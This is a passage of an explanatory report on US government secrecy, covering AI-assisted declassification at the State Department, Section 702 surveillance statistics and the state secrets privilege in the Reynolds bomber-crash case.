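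Mistaken declassification is the greater danger, and overall agreement rates of about 96% are a poor measure of it. Nearly all the cables were harmless, so a program that declassified every one would have agreed with reviewers about 98% of the time. The second check is more informative. Reviewers disagreed with about 0.5% of the software's decisions to declassify. If that rate held for the roughly 97,000 cables that the department declassified based on those decisions, a reviewer would have kept about 490 of them secret. Reviewers exempted about 2,400 cables in the whole collection, so the software may have missed around one sensitive cable in six.

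That estimate is rough, since it rests on about ten disagreements and human reviewers make mistakes too. The missed cables were 25 years old, and the department considered an error rate of about 1% acceptable. Without the software, the department might have had to choose between missing the deadline and reviewing other records less carefully.

The system cost only about $400,000, according to Federal News Network. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department had also begun posting declassified cables online every month, so researchers did not have to wait for the cables to be transferred to the National Archives.

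However, the software determines only whether the State Department still needs to protect a cable. Charlston found that it handled information from other agencies poorly, and the department was still working on a model for referrals in June 2024. Until that model works, a cable that the software clears in a fraction of a second may still wait a year for the CIA to review it. The software also learns from past decisions, so it will tend to repeat any excessive caution in them.

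Other agencies have been more hesitant. At the June 2024 meeting where the State Department presented its results, ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory working for the Defense Department, said that declassification "must remain" human-centric and that technology would never replace reviewers. It proposed a semi-automated system to assist them.

### The Public Interest Declassification Board

The agencies presented this work to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise the President on declassification. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. The board can recommend the release of a record but cannot order it, and it depends on ISOO for its staff.

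The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) describes several projects that could make automated review more reliable. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency merged 65 classification guides into one that staff can search online. The Air Force is converting its guides into a format that software can read and check for contradictions. Software cannot apply guides consistently if they contradict each other.

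The same report summarizes a 2024 conference panel that included a board member and agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors. Even a system with "six sigma" accuracy (about 3.4 errors per million decisions) could make thousands of mistakes a year. If it decided page by page, it would make about 1,500 at the volume agencies reported for fiscal 2022. Human reviewers surely make more, but officials may find a machine's mistakes harder to defend.

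The Public Interest Declassification Board took on five new or reappointed members and held eight closed meetings in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). ARLIS reported that it was testing AI models on real data, and the CIA demonstrated several tools it uses to speed up review and release. The report gives no error rates for any of them, so the State Department's figures remain the best public evidence on how well such tools work.

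The board also campaigned for the release of two sets of records from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks. They are a 7,000-word summary of the al-Qaeda material in the President's daily intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts. The commission had wanted the public to see them long before. A government shutdown delayed a public meeting of the board on the subject from October 2025 to January 2026. After the meeting, members of Congress asked the board to review specific records, and in May 2026 the board expected to send its recommendations to the President that year.

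Such requests can take a long time. In 2020 Senator Chris Murphy asked the board about three documents on election interference and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The board sent its recommendations to the President in fiscal 2022.

### Release by law or presidential order

Congress can also require the release of records on a particular subject. The best-known example, the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992, required agencies to send their records on the assassination to the National Archives and presumed that the public should see them immediately. An independent board of five private citizens could order an agency to release a record, and only the President could overrule it. Agencies had until October 2017 to release all remaining records, unless the President certified that the harm would outweigh the public interest.

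The law worked well while the independent board existed, and most of the collection was open by the late 1990s. Release of the rest depended on the President. President Trump postponed full release in 2017 and 2018, and President Biden postponed it again. In fiscal 2023 the Public Interest Declassification Board wrote to Biden to support releasing the records and requiring agencies to prepare "Transparency Plans" for those they still withheld. Trump ordered full release in January 2025, and the National Archives posted more than 60,000 pages that March, over seven years after the deadline. The hurried release exposed the Social Security numbers of living people.

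Congress passed a weaker law in 2023 for government records on unidentified anomalous phenomena, commonly called UFOs. The National Archives has set up a collection for them, but Congress dropped a proposal for another independent review board.

A President can order a release without such a law. Under the 2009 order, the Director of National Intelligence can also declassify intelligence information after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. Such releases can be fast, but the official who decides may have a political interest in the result. Critics have accused presidents of both parties of releasing the documents that help them and withholding the rest.

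In April 2009, the Obama administration released Justice Department memos that had approved harsh CIA interrogation methods. Former Vice President Dick Cheney said the public was getting only half the story and asked for two CIA reports that he believed showed the interrogations had worked. The CIA refused because the reports were the subject of a pending FOIA lawsuit, which barred a mandatory declassification review. FOIA litigation led the government to release redacted versions that August.

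The Kennedy law limits this kind of selection because it covers every record on a subject, including those that embarrass the government in power. But Congress has to choose the subject, which it can only do once people know there is something to ask about.

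## The surveillance statistics published since the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that described secret programs for collecting phone records and internet messages on a vast scale. The government responded partly by publishing statistics. Intelligence agencies now report each year how many targets they have under certain surveillance laws and how often they search the collected data for information about Americans. The public can read these figures without filing a request or waiting 25 years for declassification. But the totals depend heavily on how the agencies count, and the agencies have never published the figure their critics most want, an estimate of how many Americans' communications they collect.

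### How the reporting began

The Director of National Intelligence released the first annual statistical report in June 2014, before any law required one. Congress then wrote much of the practice into law:

- The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required yearly figures on surveillance orders, targets and searches for information about Americans, but exempted searches by the FBI. It also required the government to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for release.
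- A law signed in January 2018 made agencies keep a record of every search term about an American. It also required them to publish how often the FBI opens ordinary criminal investigations because of the surveillance, and how often prosecutors notify a court that they intend to use it.
- The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 ended the FBI's exemption and gave the government 180 days to review each significant court opinion.

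The government first published the FBI's figures voluntarily. In 2015 the intelligence agencies adopted the Principles of Intelligence Transparency, which commit them to publishing what they can while protecting sources and methods. Citing those principles, the Director of National Intelligence declassified the FBI's search counts from 2021 onward, well before the 2024 law required them. The principles are only a policy, though, and someone still has to declassify the figures. ODNI (2026) announced that Director Tulsi Gabbard had done so for the latest report.

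### Targets

Most of the figures concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, decides whether to approve the categories of intelligence the agencies want and their rules for handling it. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies obtain that message too, which they call incidental collection.

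According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. The number has risen every year since reporting began, except in 2020. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives 106,469 for 2016, so the number has more than tripled in nine years.

ODNI gives only general causes for the latest increase, such as world events and new technology, and says it often cannot disclose the specific ones without revealing sensitive information. In April 2025 the court approved a new category of collection, on international drug trafficking. This probably explains little of the rise, because the agencies had only recently begun to use it, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Staff of the Privacy and Civil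 Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, wrote the report. The board did not vote on it because there was no quorum.

A "target" can be an individual, a group, an organization or a foreign government that uses a phone number, email address or other identifier. If the NSA follows an arms dealer's phone and two email accounts, it counts three targets until it learns that one person uses all three, and then it counts one. If it follows an account that belongs to a company, the whole company can be a single target. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people under surveillance, and it leaves out everyone who only corresponds with a target.

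The number of court orders is an even poorer measure of the program's scale. The court issued three orders under Section 702 in 2025, one of them a refusal, and a single approval can cover hundreds of thousands of targets. Order counts are more informative under the older parts of FISA, where the government must show a judge probable cause for each target. The court issued 278 such orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets, 49 of them US persons. The term "US person" includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and some associations.

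### Searches for Americans

Once the agencies have collected the messages, their staff can search them for a particular American without a warrant. ODNI reports these searches in several ways:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI search terms about US persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 | A distinct term, however often the FBI uses it |
| Terms at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 | A distinct term that the NSA approves or the other two use |
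| NSA searches of metadata alone | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 | Every search |

*Source: ODNI. The FBI's years run from December to November. Metadata is information about a message, such as who sent it and when.*

The rows don't add up to a meaningful total because the agencies count differently. If an NSA analyst looks up one American's phone number 15 times in the metadata, the agency counts 15 searches, whereas the FBI counts 15 lookups of the same number as one term. None of the figures is a count of people, since one American might account for ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses.

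The FBI's total rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. The growth in targets probably explains little of the rise. The FBI can search only the messages of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, and their share of all targets fell from 3.67% in 2024 to 3.02% in 2025, which works out to a drop from about 10,700 targets to about 10,600.

Changes in method matter more in comparisons over longer periods. Figures from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board add up to about 3.4 million FBI searches for US persons in 2021, compared with 119,383 in 2022. Part of the drop occurred because the FBI began removing duplicates with the 2022 figure. Another part reflects an unusual case in early 2021, when one FBI employee ran several enormous batches of searches to find possible victims of a Russian cyberattack. These made up almost all of the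 3.2 million searches in the first half of that year. The FBI also changed its software that summer so that searches no longer included Section 702 data unless the user asked for it.

The batches inflated the total in another way. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. This cautious approach ensures that the stricter rules for such searches apply to the entire batch. The FBI ran 3,486 searches in batches in 2025, but ODNI does not report how many actually concerned Americans.

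The government publishes separate figures for searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. The 2024 law bans searches made solely for that purpose, except to prevent death or serious injury or to find material the government must preserve or hand over in a court case. The FBI ran 1,081 searches under the court-case exception in 2025, up from 113 the year before. Some of these may have helped defendants, since prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defense. The 1,081 includes repeated search terms, so it is not a share of the 7,413.

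In the summary at the front of its report, ODNI lists 113 of these searches for 2024 but 114 in which FBI staff opened the results. It explains the discrepancy in a footnote much later. Before the law passed, an FBI employee ran a search as part of routine checks for a case, and officials later found that it had broken the rules. ODNI counted it among the searches with opened results but not among those run for court cases. The 2023 figures have a similar discrepancy, with 17 searches and 21 sets of opened results, but no footnote. The second number probably covers a wider group of searches there too.

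### Names in intelligence reports

When the NSA writes a report based on intercepted messages, it usually replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". An official who receives the report can ask the NSA to reveal the name, which is called unmasking. The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities from Section 702 reports at the request of other agencies in 2025, compared with 12,873 in 2024 and 31,330 in 2023.

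ODNI attributes the 2025 increase to a single report on attempts by foreign hackers to break into critical US infrastructure, and gives the same explanation for the high figure in 2023. Many of the identities in such a report may belong to companies or possible victims, so the increase does not necessarily mean that officials had become twice as interested in Americans. ODNI does not say how many of the identities came from that report, so readers cannot work out whether all other unmasking rose or fell.

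A less prominent change, the rise in reports that openly name Americans, may matter more. The NSA can name an American in the original report if, for example, the name is necessary to understand the intelligence. Reports that did so rose by 31%, from 1,531 to 2,000, while reports with masked identities fell from 2,807 to 2,423. ODNI does not explain this shift. The unmasking count excludes openly printed names because they never need unmasking. Some of the names may come from other kinds of surveillance, because the NSA cannot readily tell which source in a mixed report supplied a name.

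Agencies sometimes revise their figures. In 2025, they received 14,174 requests to unmask Americans across all types of surveillance and approved 94% of them at least in part. That total omits one agency, whose numbers ODNI plans to add next year. ODNI has also corrected the total for 2024.

### What the court's opinions add

The surveillance court's opinions describe problems that the statistics can't show, including errors in the statistics. The government now publishes many of these opinions in redacted form, though it tends to take most of the time the law allows. It released a February 2025 ruling after 180 days and a March 2025 ruling after 178. In the February ruling, the court refused to approve the new drug-trafficking category until the NSA and the CIA added to their rules a stricter standard for information about Americans. They did, and the court approved the category in April.

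The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March ruling, *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), disclosed that the FBI had been running searches it did not count. After an ordinary search, an agent could use a "participants filter" to pick one person from a list and see only that person's messages with the targets. The FBI had treated this as sorting the results, but in February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use was a new search. The FBI then turned the filter off until it could record and count those searches.

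The filter had been in use since 2014, and nobody can reconstruct how often agents used it to look for Americans. The earlier FBI figures are therefore all incomplete, including the low of 5,518 for 2024. Some of the increase in 2025 may come from counting searches that the FBI had previously missed. ODNI does not mention the filter in its report and states that its counting methodology "does not change".

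The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal, because the filter almost always showed agents messages that their first search had already found. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the true number of searches and the rate of violations remain unknown. The filter may have exposed few additional messages, but an agent who picks an American's name from a list is looking for that American, and the statistic is supposed to count such searches. Leaving these searches uncounted also makes the FBI's compliance record less reliable. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for US persons in the year after the 2024 law followed the rules, but they audited only searches that the FBI had identified as such.

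### The missing estimate

ODNI reports how many foreigners the agencies target and how often they search the data they collect for Americans, but not how many Americans' messages they collect. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has been asking for an estimate since before the Snowden leaks. In 2012 the intelligence agencies' inspector general replied that producing one would probably impede the NSA's mission, and that NSA leaders believed the review itself would violate Americans' privacy. In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an accurate and meaningful count was not feasible.

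The agencies' main difficulty is that an email address does not show its owner's nationality. To find out whether an unknown correspondent is American, an analyst would have to investigate someone the agency otherwise had no reason to examine. Doing this for millions of messages would be intrusive and take analysts away from other work.

Critics reply that they want an estimate, which needs only a sample. The NSA has made such an estimate before. The surveillance court described in a 2011 opinion how the NSA had manually reviewed about 50,000 intercepted items and estimated from them that it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year by mistake. The government released the opinion in August 2013 after a FOIA lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The opinion also put total collection under Section 702 at more than 250 million internet communications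 a year, when there were far fewer targets than now.

Privacy groups wrote in 2015 that a limited, one-time sample would be worth the intrusion. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had recommended in 2014 that the NSA count messages with one end in the United States, which would not require anyone to establish nationality. The NSA did accept another of the board's 2014 recommendations, to publish figures on intelligence reports that mention Americans. In 2022 two Princeton computer scientists, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, proposed a cryptographic method that would let the agencies and communications companies calculate an estimate together without showing each other their data.

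Under another part of FISA, the government already estimates how many people its surveillance affects. When it obtains business records, ODNI counts the phone numbers and email addresses of targets and of everyone in contact with them. In 2025, three orders against three targets produced records on 268,369 of these phone numbers and addresses, which shows how little the number of targets reveals about the number of people affected. The count does not solve the nationality problem, because ODNI does not try to sort the phone numbers and addresses into American and foreign.

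The agencies' objection is persuasive against an exact count but much weaker against a rough estimate from phone country codes, internet addresses or a sample. The best public evidence still comes from a large collection of intercepted conversations that Snowden leaked. In 2014 the *Washington Post* found that nine out of ten account holders in the collection were not targets, and that nearly half of the files contained details the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. The conversations dated from 2009 to 2012, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the proportions have changed.

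### The statistics in Congress

Congress has to renew Section 702 every few years, so it can regularly use the published statistics in its decisions. The FBI altered its software in the summer of 2021, after the court had criticized its searches but before the bureau had published any search counts, so the statistics did not prompt its first changes. They did let outsiders see whether later reforms had worked, and in 2024 Congress wrote several of those reforms into law along with new reporting duties.

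Both sides used the figures when the law came up for renewal again in 2026. In March the government's fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) advertised a 94% drop in FBI searches for US persons since 2022. That percentage is correct, but it depends on the starting year. Searches fell 87% since 2023 but rose 34% since 2024.

A lower count of searches does not necessarily mean that the FBI reads fewer Americans' messages. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board passed on anecdotal reports from the Justice Department that some FBI staff were reading the data by hand instead of searching it, which the statistics would not count. The department also suggested that paperwork and fear of discipline were deterring justified searches, so some of the decline may be bad for security. The board also reported that FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other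 sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, figures that ODNI left out.

The government's preferred measure of the program's value has similar limits. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The underlying figure, 63% for 2025, counts every article in the briefing that contains any NSA information from the program, so it does not show how many of those articles would have been much worse without that information.

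Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12 for the first time since passing it in 2008. A procedural vote in the Senate had failed on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later, the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198 (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026).

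The statistics seem to have had little influence on this result. One dispute was over whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans, which the figures cannot settle because they do not show how many searches a judge would have approved. Politics also mattered. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyal housing finance official, to run ODNI temporarily, and Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law collapsed as a result.

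The public also lacked the most relevant document, a classified opinion of March 17, 2026, in which the surveillance court approved another year of collection. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the opinion required agencies to redesign the filtering tools they use on Americans' information. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the opinion in time for the debate. Two days before the Senate vote, Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses" and that the administration had refused to release it. He could explain the abuses only in a separate classified letter.

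If the 180-day limit ran from the date of the ruling, it expired in mid-September. The opinion was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Surveillance has continued because court approvals remain valid after the law lapses, and this one lasts until March 17, 2027. In November, members of both parties were trying to revive Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defense bill. If ODNI keeps to its usual April schedule, it will publish its next statistics a few weeks after the court's approval expires.

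## Accident reports and the state secrets privilege

When a secret program kills or injures someone, the victims or their families can sue and demand the government's records of what went wrong. The government can then claim the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set the rules for the privilege in 1953, in a case about a report on a plane crash. A victim's daughter obtained the report 47 years later and found strong evidence of negligence but very little about the secret equipment on board.

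### The crash and the lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off from an Air Force base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. At about 18,500 feet, one engine lost power and soon caught fire. The plane went into a spin and broke up over Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers, Albert Palya, William Brauner and Robert Reynolds, who worked for the electronics company RCA or its subcontractor.

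The crash was never secret. *The Irony of a Faustian Bargain* (Rudenstine, 2013) quotes the local newspaper, which reported the day after the crash that the plane had been testing secret equipment and had exploded after engine fires. But the public did not know why the engine had caught fire or why so few people had escaped.

The engineers' widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek damages from the government much as they would from a private company. To prove negligence, they asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The government gave them many other documents but withheld these.

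The government's reasons for withholding the documents changed as the case went on. It first argued that the request fell outside the rules for that stage of a lawsuit, and then that Air Force regulations kept accident reports confidential. In June 1950 Judge William Kirkpatrick ordered the government to produce them. He reasoned that the crash had destroyed much of the evidence, that the widows could not investigate it themselves, and that the survivors' memories might have changed in the 18 months since.

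The Air Force cited national security only after that ruling. Its Secretary, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, added in an affidavit that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors, at the government's expense, about anything unclassified.

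Kirkpatrick told the Air Force to show him the documents so he could check the claim. When it refused, he treated the government's negligence as established and awarded the widows a total of $225,000. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision in 1951.

### The rules the Supreme Court set

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The government had argued mainly that department heads could withhold any document whenever they thought it in the public interest. Chief Justice Vinson (1953), in *U.S. v. Reynolds*, avoided that question and relied on a narrower privilege for military secrets. He called it "well established", although he acknowledged that American courts had little experience with it. His opinion set out a procedure that courts still follow:

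1. The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after considering the matter personally. A private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
3. The judge weighs how badly the other side needs the evidence. The greater the need, the more closely the judge should examine the claim.
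4. The judge may not automatically demand to see the evidence. If the circumstances already show a reasonable danger, the judge should accept the claim without reading it, even alone in chambers.
5. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome the privilege.

Vinson found a reasonable danger that the accident report would mention the secret equipment the plane had been testing. He considered the widows' need "dubious" because they had not accepted the offer to question the survivors. Nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash, so he thought they could prove their case without touching on secrets.

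That last point could have supported the opposite result, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could probably have deleted the references to it and released the rest. Vinson did not consider this possibility or answer Kirkpatrick's point that the survivors might no longer remember what they had told investigators.

The Court sent the case back to Kirkpatrick, and the widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award. They had apparently questioned the survivors first, according to *Herring v. United States*, a brief the Department of Justice filed with the Supreme Court in 2006.

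### What the accident report contained

The Air Force barred the public from its accident reports until 1996, when it opened all those from before 1956. A private dealer bought the microfilm and sold copies online. In February 2000 Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the Waycross crash, found the dealer's website and ordered the crash file for $63. The Los Angeles Times article *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* describes her disappointment that the file's 220 pages contained almost nothing about her father's work. The Brauner family had twice filed FOIA requests about the crash and received blacked-out documents.

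The Air Force had investigated the crash twice. The first inquiry did not establish a cause. Then Frank Folsom, an RCA executive, complained to the Air Force's commanding general that the plane had a long record of mechanical trouble, and warned that RCA would slow its work until it got a satisfactory answer. The Air Force opened a second investigation and completed the report in January 1949, marking it "Secret". Rudenstine quotes its main findings:

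- The Air Force had ordered changes to B-29 engines in 1947 to remove "a definite fire hazard". Nobody had made them on this plane, and the investigators concluded that it was not safe to fly.
- The fire began when part of the exhaust system failed.
- Nobody had properly briefed the crew and passengers on emergency procedures, which broke Air Force rules.
- While trying to shut down the failing engine, the pilot hit the switch for a working one by mistake.
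- The plane had been fit to fly 48.7% of the time since April 1948, compared with an average of 57% for B-29s.

The 1947 orders required heat shields, and Rudenstine treats their absence as a cause of the fire. The investigators were more cautious, writing that failing to follow the orders "may have" made the fire worse. Even so, the report would have greatly helped the widows prove negligence.

The accident report contained little about the secret project. The investigators described the flight as a research mission for an "electronics project" and named the squadron responsible. They said the squadron's work required planes that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. They did not describe the equipment, which belonged to Project Banshee, an attempt to build a guidance system for pilotless aircraft.

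The report also contradicted two written answers the government had given the widows. The government had told them that the engine fire was extinguished, but the fire spread to the wing. It had also answered "no" when they asked whether anyone had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating or fire. Rudenstine concludes that both answers were deliberate lies. The first might have been careless, since one survivor recalled that the extinguishers put the fire out for a few seconds, but the second is much harder to excuse. The government lawyer who signed the answers had relied on information from the Air Force and had not seen the report.

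### Why the Third Circuit found no fraud

Loether and the other families tried to reopen the case. In 2003 the Supreme Court refused, without explanation, to hear their claim that the government had deceived the Court. They then sued in Philadelphia for the $55,000 difference between the award and the settlement, plus half a century of interest, a total of about $1.14 million. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) reported that the government denied any fraud in January 2004 and asked the court to dismiss the suit. The trial judge dismissed it that September.

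In *Herring v. United States*, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Aldisert (2005) wrote that to reopen a final judgment for fraud on the court, the families had to show an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was directed at the court and in fact deceived it. He compared the task to scaling a "steep cliff-face".

The families accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, so Aldisert required them to show at least that the sworn statements had no reasonable, truthful interpretation. Finletter had objected to disclosing the plane's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families read this as a claim about the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. Aldisert thought "its" more naturally referred to the plane, which is how the widows' own lawyers had read it in their Supreme Court brief in the 1950s. The report did contain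 information about how the B-29 worked, so on that reading Finletter's claim was true and not perjury.

Aldisert therefore did not need to decide whether the report contained military secrets. He added in a footnote that if he had needed to, he would have given the government some deference, because nobody could now be sure which details would have interested a Soviet spy. He did not discuss the two inaccurate written answers, which are better evidence of deception than Finletter's vague claim. The ruling establishes that a court could read the claim as truthful, which is much weaker than establishing that the Air Force was right to make it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2006.

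### Concealment or caution

The government defends the claim by pointing to its Cold War setting. The Soviet Union had built its own bomber by copying B-29s that landed on its territory in 1944. The trial judge in *Herring* thought that a description of the plane's engine faults and their fixes might therefore have helped Soviet engineers. The Department of Justice also argued that an adversary could have used the details about the squadron and its planes to learn about Banshee. On this view, the newspaper stories did not matter because they were not official confirmation.

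Rudenstine answers most of these points from the public record. In November 1949, months before Finletter made his claim, the *New York Times* reported that the Air Force was grounding B-29s that it had not modernized, and quoted a senior general who blamed "too many engine fires". The accident report did not explain how the heat shields worked. Newspapers had also covered the Air Force's experiments with remote-controlled planes. The Air Force also had reasons to avoid embarrassment. It had been a separate service only since 1947, was competing with the Navy for money, and needed civilian engineers who were becoming reluctant to fly in its planes.

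These two accounts are partly compatible. A cautious officer in 1950 could honestly have wanted to protect the few lines about the squadron's work, but that does not explain withholding the findings on maintenance and safety briefings from the widows. The timing of the claim and the false answer about engine changes suggest that at least some officials wanted to hide the negligence, although Finletter and Harmon may not have shared that motive.

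A judge could have withheld only the report's sensitive lines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court should have let the widows' award stand or had a judge read the report. The journalist Adam Liptak, in a review quoted by the ABA Journal, warned that the privilege can "easily turn into a device to conceal government misconduct". But Kate Martin, of the Center for National Security Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that courts often learn after a case that the facts were wrong, and that this does not undercut the privilege. She is right that governments have real secrets to protect in court, but the facts of *Reynolds* count against the fourth step of Vinson's procedure, which lets a judge accept a claim without reading the evidence.

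### The privilege in later cases

The Los Angeles Times counted five government claims of the privilege between 1953 and 1970, and 50 between 1970 and 1994. Some of these cases also concerned failed equipment. In 1987 Iraqi missiles struck the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 of its crew. Their families sued the contractors responsible for the ship's missile defenses, and the government used the privilege to stop the case. In 2003 the government used it to stop a suit by an engineer who accused a contractor of submitting false test results for an antimissile vehicle.

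In *Reynolds*, the privilege excluded a piece of evidence and the lawsuit continued. Courts now sometimes dismiss the whole suit because the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret, the defendant needs it for a valid defense, or a trial would create too great a risk of accidental disclosure.

The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege in two decisions in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner sought testimony from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation into his torture at a secret prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him in Poland. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could refuse to confirm this, because confirmation by the contractors could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services. It ordered the lower court to dismiss the request. Justice Elena Kagan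 agreed that the location was privileged but would have let the case continue with references to Poland removed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, cited the *Reynolds* accident report as a warning against accepting such claims too easily.

In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance law lets judges privately examine secret material to decide whether electronic surveillance was legal. The men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege in cases like theirs, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Samuel Alito, who had been on the Third Circuit panel in *Herring*, wrote the opinion. The Court did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the case had to end.

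The government still uses the privilege in very different cases. In March 2025, the Trump administration invoked it to avoid giving a federal judge details of flights that took Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. More recently, the government used it to defeat a suit accusing it of infringing a patent and copyrights on identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

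### How the privilege differs from Exemption 1

The privilege and FOIA's Exemption 1 can protect the same document, but they work differently:

| | Exemption 1 | State secrets privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims it | The agency that holds the record | The head of the department that controls the information |
| Kind of case | A request for records, or a lawsuit to obtain them | A civil lawsuit in which the secret would be evidence, even one between private parties |
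| What it protects | Information properly classified under an executive order | Information whose exposure would endanger national security |
| Does need matter? | No | It affects how closely the judge examines the claim, but cannot defeat a valid one |
| If the claim succeeds | The agency withholds the exempt text and releases what it can separate | The evidence is unavailable, and the case may end |
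| If the claim fails | The record becomes public unless another exemption applies | The other side gets the evidence, possibly under an order to keep it confidential |

The privilege therefore harms the victims more, because they can lose their compensation as well as the information. But defeating the privilege may do less for the public, since the government could have settled with the widows at the start and kept the accident report secret.

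Judges in FOIA cases have clearer authority to read a disputed record, although they often choose not to. In the boat strikes suit, a judge gave the government until October 14, 2026, to hand over the legal memo so he could decide whether to release it, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). Kirkpatrick issued a similar order in 1950, but the Supreme Court held that the Air Force did not have to comply.

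### Learning about accidents in secret programs

The widows knew what to ask for because people in Waycross had seen the plane come down. When an accident happens inside a laboratory or a computer system, including an accident involving an AI model, outsiders may have no reason to suspect that a report exists.

Contractors may not learn much more. RCA had lost employees and could threaten to delay the Air Force's research, which was enough to prompt a second investigation. Yet the Air Force refused to show Folsom the report. Six weeks after Air Force investigators concluded that the plane was unsafe, a general assured him that the Air Force never let planes fly when their safety was in question, except in extreme emergencies.

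The government can also keep accident records confidential without citing national security. Harmon had argued that witnesses would speak less freely if the Air Force published their statements. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument, holding that Exemption 5 protects confidential statements to Air Force safety investigators. The military has a good reason for this confidentiality, since a mechanic who expects to appear in a lawsuit may not admit a mistake that could cause another crash. The Air Force partly avoids the conflict between candor and disclosure by holding a separate investigation to collect evidence for lawsuits and discipline. This helps the public only if the Air Force can release that investigation's findings, which it may be unable to do when the program is secret.

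The Waycross report became public because the Air Force opened a whole class of old records at once, so nobody had to decide whether this report was embarrassing, and the families did not have to persuade a judge. But the families waited nearly half a century, and other records of military disasters have stayed secret for longer. The NSA still has not had to release a report on the *Liberty*, a US intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked in 1967. Nearly six decades after the attack, the Ninth Circuit upheld the agency's refusal, ruling that Congress had placed the report outside FOIA, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*.

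## Programs whose existence was secret

A requester has to describe the records they want, which is hard if the government will not admit that the organization holding them exists. The Defense Department created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, on September 6, 1961, but did not officially acknowledge it until September 18, 1992. The pictures from Corona, the first US photographic spy satellites, stayed secret until 1995.

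### From an open program to a secret one

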